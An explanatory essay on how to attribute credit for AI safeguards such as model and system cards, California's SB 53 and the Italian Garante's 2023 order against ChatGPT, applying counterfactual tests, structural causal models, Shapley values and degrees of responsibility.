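# Methods for attributing credit for AI safeguards to the actors who produced them

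## What a safeguard is, who the actors are and what credit means

An AI safeguard is a specific measure to reduce harm from an AI system, such as a test, a restriction, a disclosure or a monitoring duty. Attribution is a reasoned judgement about which actors brought a safeguard about and how much each contributed. Companies, legislators, campaigners and researchers all make such judgements, often about themselves, and they often disagree. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because many people work on a safeguard between the first suggestion and routine use, and because the word "credit" covers several relations a person can have to a safeguard.

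Several actors can claim credit for the same safeguard, as model documentation shows. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases a major model, it often publishes a "system card", a report on the risks the company looked for, what its testers found and what it changed as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included one as an appendix. OpenAI can say that it wrote this card nearly three years before California made such disclosures compulsory. A group made up mostly of Google researchers can say that in 2018 they proposed a standard document for every released model. Meta, which owns Instagram, can say that it published a "system card" in February 2022. California's legislators can say that until 2026 their state's law allowed developers of the largest models to stop publishing such disclosures. All four statements are true, and each concerns a different part of the safeguard's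 history.

### Five stages in a safeguard's history

That history can be divided into five stages. At the proposal stage, someone describes the measure and argues for it. First adoption comes when an organisation starts using it, and spread when others follow. A legal duty makes the measure compulsory. Working practice is what organisations do day to day once the measure is supposedly in place. Not every safeguard follows this order. For example, a legislature can impose a measure that no company has tried.

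The proposal for model documentation dates to October 2018, when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues first circulated *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They published it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, so citations give both years. The paper recommended that every released model come with a one- or two-page record stating who built it, what uses the builders intended, what data they tested it on and how well it performed, with separate results for different groups of people and for combinations such as age and race. They were responding to a series of discoveries about biased systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

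Mitchell and colleagues named three predecessors of this proposal: "datasheets" that describe the data behind a model, a reporting standard in medicine, and the component datasheets of the electronics industry. They also cited a legal precedent, the US Food and Drug Administration's 1998 requirement that clinical trial results be broken down by age, race and gender.

First adoption is harder to date because it depends on what counts as the safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues included two finished cards in their paper, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments, so in the narrowest sense the proposers were also the first adopters. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta later proposed the system card in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* on 22 February 2022, and the company released a prototype for Instagram's feed ranking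 the next day. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the company moved from documenting single models to documenting whole systems because a product combines several models, and the same image classifier may flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another.

OpenAI adopted the name "system card" within months. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) dates the first preview of that image generator to April 2022, and the generator's system card probably dates from about then. Meta wanted to explain to Instagram's users why they see what they see, while OpenAI's cards cover misuse, outside experts' attempts to provoke harmful output, and the company's countermeasures. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards".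 Adopters seldom acknowledge their sources so plainly. The footnote is good evidence of where the idea came from but weaker evidence that the earlier work caused OpenAI to publish its cards, because OpenAI might have published something similar under another name.

Model cards and similar documents spread for several reasons. Amazon's cloud division launched its own "AI Service Cards" at its 2022 conference, beginning with services for face matching, identity documents and speech transcription, and AWS (2022) presented them as a response to customers who were asking for transparency. Developers who share their models openly also had a commercial reason. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Mitchell and colleagues had expected such an incentive, since a card helps prospective users choose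 between models. By September 2026, most frontier models (the most capable ones) came with some mixture of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, according to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*.

The legal duty in California comes from Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the bill was introduced on 7 January 2025, that the governor signed it on 29 September and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk,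 which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies can comply by putting all this into "a system card or model card". The legislature thus wrote an existing practice into law, which is known as codification.

The statutory list overlaps only partly with the 2018 proposal. Both include release date, intended uses, limits on use and a way to contact the developer. The statute's list omits separate results for demographic groups, which Mitchell and colleagues put at the centre, and catastrophic risk was not what prompted the model card. Who first proposed the safeguard therefore depends on how it is described. "A standard public document for each released model" traces back to 2018, while "a public summary of catastrophic-risk tests" traces to other people. Anyone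 who makes an attribution should settle on a precise description first, since a loose one lets almost any earlier idea count as the origin.

The European Union's AI Act requires model providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a transparency report no later than deployment, as California's statute does, according to The Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, an attribution that needs the same checking as any other.

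In practice, disclosure can fall short of both proposals and legal requirements. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares two model cards by Meta. The card for the language model LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. The card for its successor, LLaMA 2, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Campsie and colleagues found in 2026 that laboratories test different things, or run the same benchmark under different settings, so readers struggle to compare one model's documents with another's.

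### The actors

Developers are the companies that build and release models. They appear in almost every attribution because they have to carry out any measure inside their own company. Legislators write legal duties, and regulators administer them. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general pursues violations.

Litigants are people or organizations that go to court, where a judgment or settlement can force a change. They could influence model documentation, but so far they mostly have not. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains how private parties could use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce AB 2013, the state's training-data disclosure law, but describes current enforcement as weak.

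Researchers propose safeguards and find the faults that make them seem necessary. Evaluation nonprofits test models or draw up standards for testing and reporting. Outside experts also contribute to work published under a developer's name. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges some forty outside testers and adds that their participation is not an endorsement. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, publishes recommendations on disclosure. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask which readers company reports should serve and what decisions those readers face. The article discloses that Wallace works for Partnership on AI and that Allison-Hope has it as a client.

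Campaigners press for a measure from outside. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. Journalists publicise failures and ask companies questions that they must answer in public. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, one reporter asked OpenAI why it had given commercial users access to the language model GPT-3 while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team conceded that the approach should "maybe" change for future models, and the reporter later noted that it had changed for DALL·E 2. This sequence is equally consistent with some influence by the reporter and with a change that OpenAI's policy staff already wanted.

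These categories describe roles, and one person or organisation can hold several. Eight of the nine people who proposed model cards gave Google email addresses, so a tally that gave separate shares to "researchers" and "Google" would count those eight twice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed SB 53, and in October 2026 it presented US lawmakers with a draft bill of its own, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. People also change roles. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* list moves to California's Office of Emergency Services, the funder Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and OpenAI. An attribution therefore has to state whether it concerns people or organisations, and in which role.

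### Authorship, causation and desert

The question of who deserves credit for a safeguard can be about authorship, causation or desert. Authorship concerns who thought of the safeguard. Dates, drafts and citations usually settle this once everyone agrees on how to describe the safeguard. Causation concerns who made the safeguard happen, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Desert concerns who merits praise, which depends on the actor's motives, what the actor gave up to act, and whether the law already required the action.

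The history of SB 53 shows how the three can differ. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced it in an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have set up a regulatory framework for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened an expert group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener sought to put the report's recommendations into law through SB 53. The expert group has a strong claim to authorship of the policy. The causes include the sponsors and Wiener, and arguably the failed bill, since the governor convened the group after vetoing it.

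Industry groups that argued against SB 53 also helped determine what California's safeguard contains. To meet their objections, the bill's drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But few people would praise these groups for the transparency reports that stayed in the bill.

An actor can also deserve credit without having caused a safeguard. Wiener might merit praise for SB 1047 even if it had led to nothing. Conversely, someone who thinks SB 53 too weak may accept every causal claim about it and still withhold praise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The methods in the following sections deal mainly with causation. They use authorship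 as evidence, because taking an idea from someone else is a sign of that person's influence. Desert requires a moral judgement about motives and duties, which a causal finding can inform but not settle.

Knowing what caused a safeguard has practical uses. A foundation choosing between paying researchers to design reporting formats and paying campaigners to push for statutes wants to know which of them moved companies in the past. Governments need to know whether voluntary action is enough. California's legislature concluded that it was not. It found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by contrast describes a federal administration that has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards, while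 bills with mandatory requirements have yet to become law. If customer demand and professional habit spread the system card, that policy may preserve it. But if companies published cards largely because they expected legislation, the practice could weaken once legislation looks less likely. Knowing the cause also helps outsiders check actors' claims. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks, but the ban probably doesn't cover a company's claim that it acted first or unprompted, so checking such claims is left to journalists, researchers and rivals.

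## Testing whether a safeguard would exist without a given actor

The most common way to test a causal claim is to ask what would have happened if the actor had not acted. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In negligence cases, a claimant normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Under this test, an act was a but-for cause of an AI safeguard on a given date if the safeguard was in place on that date and would not have been without the act.

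An analyst has to specify the act, the safeguard, the place and the date before applying the test. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and within weeks OpenAI changed ChatGPT. An analyst could test whether new users in Italy would have had to give their date of birth on 30 April 2023 if the Garante had not issued that order, but "Did the Garante make ChatGPT safer?" is too vague to test. The result may differ for another safeguard, another country or a later date.

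### Choosing the alternative history

The result depends on how the analyst constructs a history without the act. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in *Counterfactuals* (1973). On his view, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and B resembles ours more closely than any world with A but without B. He explained in a 1979 article which resemblances matter most. Roughly, the closest worlds match our history exactly until shortly before the event, then depart from it through a small, local change.

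The Italian case can be tested with a very small change to the facts. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, records that the authority's president issued the March 2023 order under an urgent procedure. The analyst can suppose that he left the matter to the slower ordinary procedure, while ChatGPT was still available in Italy, the data breach that prompted the inquiry had still happened, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applied. Removing the GDPR would be a much larger change, and would test the contribution of the EU's legislators instead of the Garante's.

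In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), the political scientist James Fearon added the requirement that the supposition be compatible with the facts and theories used to work out its consequences. Philosophers call this compatibility cotenability. For example, someone might argue that OpenAI would have added an age check anyway because European regulators always intervene after a serious breach. This contradicts the argument's own supposition that a European regulator did not intervene after a serious breach.

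In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out six standards for judging counterfactuals. An analyst should state the supposed change and its result clearly, link them with assumptions consistent with the change (cotenability), rewrite as little history as possible, and respect established theory and known statistical patterns. The counterfactual should also have implications that someone can check against real cases. For example, if the Garante's order, and not OpenAI's own plans, led to age verification in Italy, we would expect OpenAI not to have introduced the same system in countries where no regulator had demanded it.

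### When more than one cause was enough

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a safeguard is overdetermined, meaning that two causes were each enough to produce it. In 2027, a developer covered by both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act will have to produce a transparency report under each. If California repealed its statute, New York's would still compel the report, and vice versa. Testing the statutes one at a time therefore suggests that neither causes the report, even though the report is compulsory because of them.

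Preemption, in which one cause produces the safeguard before another already under way can do so, causes a similar failure. (In US law the word also refers to federal law overriding state law, which is unrelated.) Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes a likely example. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent halt to the use of EU users' public posts on X to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended on that basis in September. If the judge would have granted the order, the training would have stopped without X's agreement, so the agreement was not a but-for cause of the halt, even though it is what actually stopped the training. Nobody knows how the judge would have ruled, so the preemption is probable but not proven.

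J. L. Mackie's article *Causes and Conditions* (1965) offers a partial repair. Mackie observed that an effect usually follows from a set of conditions, and that several different sets may each be enough to produce it. A cause is typically an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. "Necessary" here means that the set would not be enough without that part. The Garante's order against ChatGPT fits this description. An order alone cannot make a company redesign its product, as the Garante's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek shows. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary reports that DeepSeek failed to engage with European requirements and that its service is effectively excluded from Italy. The order against ChatGPT worked in combination with OpenAI's wish to return to the Italian market and its ability to meet most of the Garante's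 conditions.

The California and New York statutes are also INUS conditions, since each completes a set of conditions sufficient to compel the report. But Mackie held that an INUS condition caused an event on a particular occasion only if no other sufficient set was present. Under his account, each statute therefore contributes to a report in 2027, but neither can be identified as its cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, went further in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They represent a case as variables connected by equations, which state what value each variable would take given the others. The analyst then checks whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause while holding some of the other variables fixed. For Grok, the variables are whether X agrees, whether the court orders a halt and whether the training stops. The equations, on the assumption that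 the judge would have granted the order, are:

- the court orders a halt if X does not agree;
- the training stops if X agrees or the court orders a halt.

X agreed to stop the training, the court made no order, and the training stopped. If X had refused, the court would have ordered it to stop, so the training would have stopped anyway and X's agreement fails the simple but-for test. The analyst therefore supposes that X refused and the court still made no order. The training would then have continued, so X's agreement was an actual cause. The Irish regulator's application passes even the but-for test, provided that X would not have stopped unprompted, because without the application there would have been neither an agreement nor an order.

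Under the 2005 definition, the analyst can suppose that New York's duty is absent and check whether the report then depends on California's. It does, so each statute counts as a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision allows variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that version, the two statutes together are the cause, and each is part of it. Either result is better than concluding that the report has no cause.

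These repairs depend on what the analyst's model includes. If it omits the possible court order, X's agreement looks indispensable. The repairs also show only whether something was a cause. X's agreement counts as a cause of the halt even if it brought the halt forward by only a few weeks, and a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary agreements would want to know how much sooner the halt came.

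### How much sooner, stronger or wider

It is usually more informative to ask how much sooner, stronger or wider a safeguard was because of an actor than to ask whether it would exist without that actor. Suppose a regulator secures a safeguard that stays in force for the 36 months an analyst examines. The analyst estimates that, without the regulator, there was a 50% chance the safeguard would have arrived 12 months late, a 30% chance it would have arrived 24 months late and a 20% chance nobody would have adopted it.

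| Without the regulator | Probability | Months in force | Probability × months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure arrives 12 months late | 50% | 24 | 12.0 |
| Measure arrives 24 months late | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Nobody adopts the measure | 20% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Expected total | 100% | | 15.6 |

The regulator therefore added 36 − 15.6 = 20.4 months of protection. Multiplying each delay by its probability, with non-adoption counted as a 36-month delay, gives the same figure: 6 + 7.2 + 7.2 = 20.4. The regulator accounts for more than half of the protection people had during those three years, but a yes-or-no test at month 36 would probably have credited it with nothing, because there was an 80% chance that the measure would have arrived by then anyway.

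The length of the window affects the result. Over 60 months, with the same probabilities, the measure would have been in force for an expected 34.8 months without the regulator, so the regulator added 25.2 months. This is more than it added over the shorter window, but its share of the window falls from 57% to 42% because most of the delays end early. An analyst should therefore choose the window before estimating the delays and give a reason for the choice, such as the expected life of a product.

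The two histories can differ in the strength of the safeguard as well as its timing. In June 2024, the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, removal of identifying details and filters on the models' output. Since the training went ahead, the regulator's main contribution was to strengthen the terms. In the 36-month example, if the version that would have arrived without the regulator had been only half as protective, its 15.6 months would count as 7.8 and the regulator's contribution would rise to 28.2. The weight of one half is a judgment, so a report should show the months separately to let readers apply their own.

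Reach needs the same treatment, because a measure can cover one country or a whole continent. The contributions of different actors cannot be added together. If no safeguard was possible without the developer, the developer's contribution in the example is 36 months, while the regulator's is still 20.4. Dividing a single total between them requires a different method.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, and OpenAI told the Garante that 440 people in Italy were potentially affected. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports, and its order of 30 March covered much more than the fault. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for using that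 data for training, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages although its terms excluded children under 13. After the order, ChatGPT went offline in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban subject to nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining the training to users and non-users, and show it to users before they registered. It had to give non-users a way to object to the use of their data and a way to have errors about them corrected or, failing that, deleted. It had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, let users object to the use of their conversations, and ask for users' ages when service resumed. The other two conditions were a public information campaign by 15 May and a plan for age verification by 31 May.

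OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and the service returned. *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a note by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens, not only Italians, refuse the use of their data for training.

OpenAI made its changes after the Garante issued its order and set conditions, and service then resumed, but the case for crediting the Garante is stronger for some changes than for others. It is weakest for the opt-out for users' conversations. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to opt out through its support channels since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and through an online form since February 2023. If so, the opt-out already existed before the order, though the order made the form easier to find.

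It is less clear whether OpenAI would have named a legal basis for training without the Garante's order of 30 March 2023. OpenAI said that it and its outside lawyers began documenting its "legitimate interest" in training (one of the grounds that the GDPR allows) on 11 January and finished a draft on 24 February, and that it updated its privacy policy on 14 March to mention legitimate interests. These steps suggest that the work was already in progress before the order. The draft is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because its date comes from a document that OpenAI updated and submitted on 19 May. The Garante objected that nothing in the file showed that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before it started training, but attribution depends on what OpenAI had done by 30 March. On balance, OpenAI would probably have named the same basis without the order, perhaps a little later.

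Age checks are the strongest case for crediting the Garante. OpenAI had no age check at registration before the order, and the Garante states that the company committed to considering one only after the April conditions. OpenAI replied that Italian law and the GDPR did not require age verification and that it had complied voluntarily with the two conditions on age checks to go beyond market practice. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may have believed it had no legal duty and still have acted because the Garante had made an age check a condition of lifting the ban.

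OpenAI's decision to limit age verification to Italy supports this reading. In September 2023 it chose Yoti to verify ages, with methods that eventually included a selfie-based age estimate, an identity document scan and a small credit card authorisation. The risk assessment it gave the Garante in November covered a system adopted only for users in Italy. If OpenAI had planned the system for its own reasons, it would probably not have confined it to the one country whose regulator had demanded it. This limits the Garante's credit, since its best-supported achievement reached only one country. The age check introduced in April was also looser than the Garante's condition, which called for excluding everyone who stated an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted users aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had consented.

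The notice for people who did not use ChatGPT falls between these cases. OpenAI argued that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and other communications about its work since 2016, but its privacy policy on 30 March covered only users. The notice and the objection form for non-users followed in April. Since the GDPR already required such information, someone else might have pressed OpenAI into providing it later, so the order probably brought it forward by a matter of months.

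OpenAI did less than the Garante asked on two of the conditions. It did not build a tool to correct errors about people, but said that research was continuing and let people send requests by email or through its form. Its information campaign consisted mainly of an interview, notices in two newspapers and a page on its website, and the Garante objected that OpenAI had launched it without first agreeing on the content. A Cross-Border Data Forum commentary says OpenAI deployed an age verification system "within weeks", but at that point OpenAI only asked users their ages.

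### Whether another regulator would have acted

Estimating the delay requires asking who else might have forced the same changes. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations in the spring of 2023, and European regulators set up a joint task force in April. None of these authorities has published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and the task force's May 2024 report offered only preliminary views.

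These authorities also had little time to act. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than eleven months after the Italian order, and other national authorities then sent their files to Ireland. The Irish regulator did intervene over training data, but its actions against Meta and X began in June and August 2024, more than 14 months after the Italian order. It therefore seems plausible that, without the order, the notice and objection form for non-users would have come at least a year later. Because the Irish actions concerned training data, they are weak evidence about age checks, which would probably have been delayed longer, though this is much less certain.

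The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary more broadly attributes OpenAI's European presence, its appointment of a data protection officer and its European privacy policy partly to the investigations and the task force, and adds that "none of that would have happened on a voluntary basis". But OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and says that it was already preparing to do so when the breach occurred. The investigations therefore could not have prompted that step, though the GDPR itself may well have.

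### What became of the fine

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. After OpenAI challenged the decision, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante should have transferred the unfinished case to Ireland once the Irish regulator became the lead authority in February 2024. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds, so she did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the fine was too high.

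The published reasons became available only on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). In March the Garante had not yet said whether it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged violations, according to its analysis *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Legal scholars Christakis and Monga doubt in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that it can, because OpenAI's conduct at launch predates its Irish establishment. If they are right, no authority may be able to penalise that conduct.

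The annulment does not reduce the Garante's credit for the changes of April 2023. The fine came 19 months after those changes, so it cannot have caused them. The court also did not annul the orders of March and April 2023, which the Garante issued before Ireland became the lead authority. The annulment does reduce the Garante's credit for the information campaign, since OpenAI no longer has to run the six-month version that the Garante wanted.

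### Two objections to the method

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the Garante had not acted. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and it applies to medicine as much as to politics. Refusing to consider what would have happened does not make a sceptic neutral, because "OpenAI would have done it anyway" and "OpenAI would never have done it voluntarily" are both claims about it. An analyst can only compare the evidence for each claim, chiefly what the company had begun before the order and what it did in places where the order did not apply.

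Both comparisons have weaknesses in the Italian case. Companies rarely publish their plans, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's comes from its own legal defence. Other European countries are a poor comparison group for the objection form because OpenAI offered it across the EU. Age verification is easier to judge because OpenAI kept it to Italy. When the evidence is this uncertain, an analyst should report a wider range of delays and the assumptions behind it. For example, if the age check would have arrived between one year later and not at all without the Garante, then the Garante added between 12 and 36 months of age checks over a three-year window.

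Another objection is that the test does not specify what would have happened in the actor's absence. "Without the Garante" could mean that the Garante opened an ordinary inquiry but imposed no ban, that it did nothing while other regulators carried on, or that no European regulator did anything. On the first reading, OpenAI would probably still have written a notice for non-users, but with less urgency. On the second, if the other regulators were following the Italian example, they might not have investigated so soon, and the analyst cannot count them as independent replacements. The third reading removes every European regulator, so it measures their combined effect and cannot support a claim about the Garante alone.

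The rule of changing as little history as possible favours the version with the ordinary inquiry, which requires only that one official make a different procedural choice. A funder deciding whether to support an organisation at all may reasonably prefer the version in which the organisation is absent, because that matches its decision. The funder should then account for the staff, money and political attention that would have gone elsewhere, some of it perhaps to another group working on the same safeguard.

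## Dividing credit when several actors contributed

Even when each actor's but-for contribution is correct, the contributions often add up to more than the safeguard's total effect. In the 36-month example, the developer's 36 months and the regulator's 20.4 add up to 56.4 because both figures include the 20.4 months that needed both actors.

The excess can grow with the number of actors. Suppose a researcher proposes a safety test, and an analyst scores the resulting protection from 0 to 100. The score is 0 if nobody acts on the proposal, 60 if either a company or a regulator does, and 100 if both do. Without the proposal, the company and the regulator would have achieved nothing, so the researcher's but-for contribution is 100. Removing either the company or the regulator lowers the score from 100 to 60, so each contributes 40. The three contributions add up to 180. A foundation that funded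 all three actors and added up their reports would be double counting, and would believe it had bought nearly twice the protection that exists. For an overdetermined safeguard, the sum is too small because each contribution is 0.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group produces together. It supposes that the actors join one at a time, credits each with what it adds on joining, and averages the result over every possible order. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives the formula for actor i's share:

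φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of actors, S is a group that includes actor i, |S| is the number of actors in that group, and v(S) is the value the group would produce by itself. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which i joins exactly when the rest of S is already there. With three actors there are six orders:

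| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Company adds | Regulator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, company, regulator | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Researcher, regulator, company | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Company, researcher, regulator | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Regulator, researcher, company | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Company, regulator, researcher | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator, company, researcher | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

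Before rounding, the shares total exactly 100. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the value of the whole group. Symmetry means that two actors who would add the same amount to every group receive the same share. The null player axiom means that an actor who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Additivity means that dividing two totals separately, such as protection against cyberattacks and protection against biological weapons, and then adding each actor's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined total.

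With two actors, each gets credit for what it would have produced alone, and they split the rest equally. In the 36-month example, the developer alone would have produced an expected 15.6 months, and the regulator alone would have produced none. Each gets half of the remaining 20.4 months, so the developer is credited with 25.8 months and the regulator with 10.2.

### Degree of responsibility

Some outcomes have no quantity to divide, because a safeguard is either in place or not. For these outcomes, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the structural equations of the previous section with a "degree of responsibility". An actor scores 0 if they are not a cause of the outcome and 1/(k+1) if they are, where k is the smallest number of other things an analyst must change before the outcome depends on that actor.

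Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the vote is 6–5, each of the winner's six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If it is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so the degree is 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares. They total 6 in the 6–5 election and about 1.8 in the 11–0 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement, notes that the degree "does not act like probability at all".

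The measure suits overdetermined safeguards. In 2027, California's and New York's statutes will each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for a developer's compulsory transparency report, and an equivalent duty in a third state would reduce each to 1/3. A low score here does not imply criticism of a legislature. Chockler and Halpern use low scores as a sign that a computer system can survive the failure of one part, and the report would likewise still be compulsory if one statute were repealed.

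The score depends on which changes the analyst allows. The 2014 restatement describes two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes. If each must cast all their votes the same way, the smaller voter can never affect the result and scores 0. If the larger voter may split their votes 4–4, the smaller one could become decisive and scores 1/2.

X's agreement to stop training Grok on EU users' posts raises the same problem. If an analyst holds the court's inaction fixed, the agreement gets a degree of 1. But this requires a scenario in which X refused and the court still did nothing, which contradicts the assumption that the judge was ready to grant the order. An analyst who rules out that scenario must instead suppose that the judge was less willing. That is one change, so the degree falls to 1/2.

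### The argument for shares

The Shapley value's keenest advocates are effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Shapley values*, posted on the movement's online forum, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2019) argued that people should maximise their Shapley shares instead of their but-for impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project costs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good, while two smaller projects cost $1,000 and yield 10 units each. If both give to the joint project, each has a but-for impact of 15 units, because the project would have failed without either of them. Maximising but-for impact therefore leads each to prefer the joint project, although the two smaller projects together would have yielded 20 units. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 units each for the joint project and 10 each for the smaller ones, so maximising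 those shares leads to the better outcome.

Shapley shares also assign blame in cases where the but-for test assigns none. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, and release it freely. He assumes that the first release causes all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. The other nine would have released the model anyway, so each person's but-for contribution is 0, but each person's Shapley share is a loss of 1 million units. *Shapley values*, a reference page on the EA Forum, recommends these shares as a correction when several organisations report but-for figures for the same result.

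The rule also ignores who moved first, which Sempere expects to be its most controversial feature. He defends it as a way to stop people from timing their contributions to claim more credit. A company would therefore get the same share of credit for an AI safeguard whether it adopted a test before or after the regulator acted, as long as the value of each group of actors is the same in both cases.

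### What the shares depend on

Shapley shares require more guesswork than the but-for test. Three actors can form seven groups, and an analyst observes only the one in which all three took part. The but-for test requires three guesses, one for the absence of each actor, while Shapley shares require six, one for each unobserved group. With ten actors the numbers are 10 and 1,022. The additional guesses are also harder to defend, because they involve the absence of several actors at once and so depart further from what happened.

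Changing one guess can change the result substantially. If the company and the regulator would have reached a score of 50 without the researcher, the researcher's share drops from 53.3 to 36.7. In the Italian case, if OpenAI was indispensable throughout, the Garante's estimated 12 to 36 months of age checks become a Shapley share of 6 to 18 months, or 17% to 50% of the total. Most of that range comes from not knowing what OpenAI would have done by itself, and the formula does not narrow it.

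The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the actors. Suppose the regulator in the three-actor illustration is really two bodies, such as a ministry and an inspectorate, and both must act. The shares become 45 for the researcher, 25 for the company and 15 for each body. The regulator's combined share rises from 23.3 to 30, although nobody did anything different.

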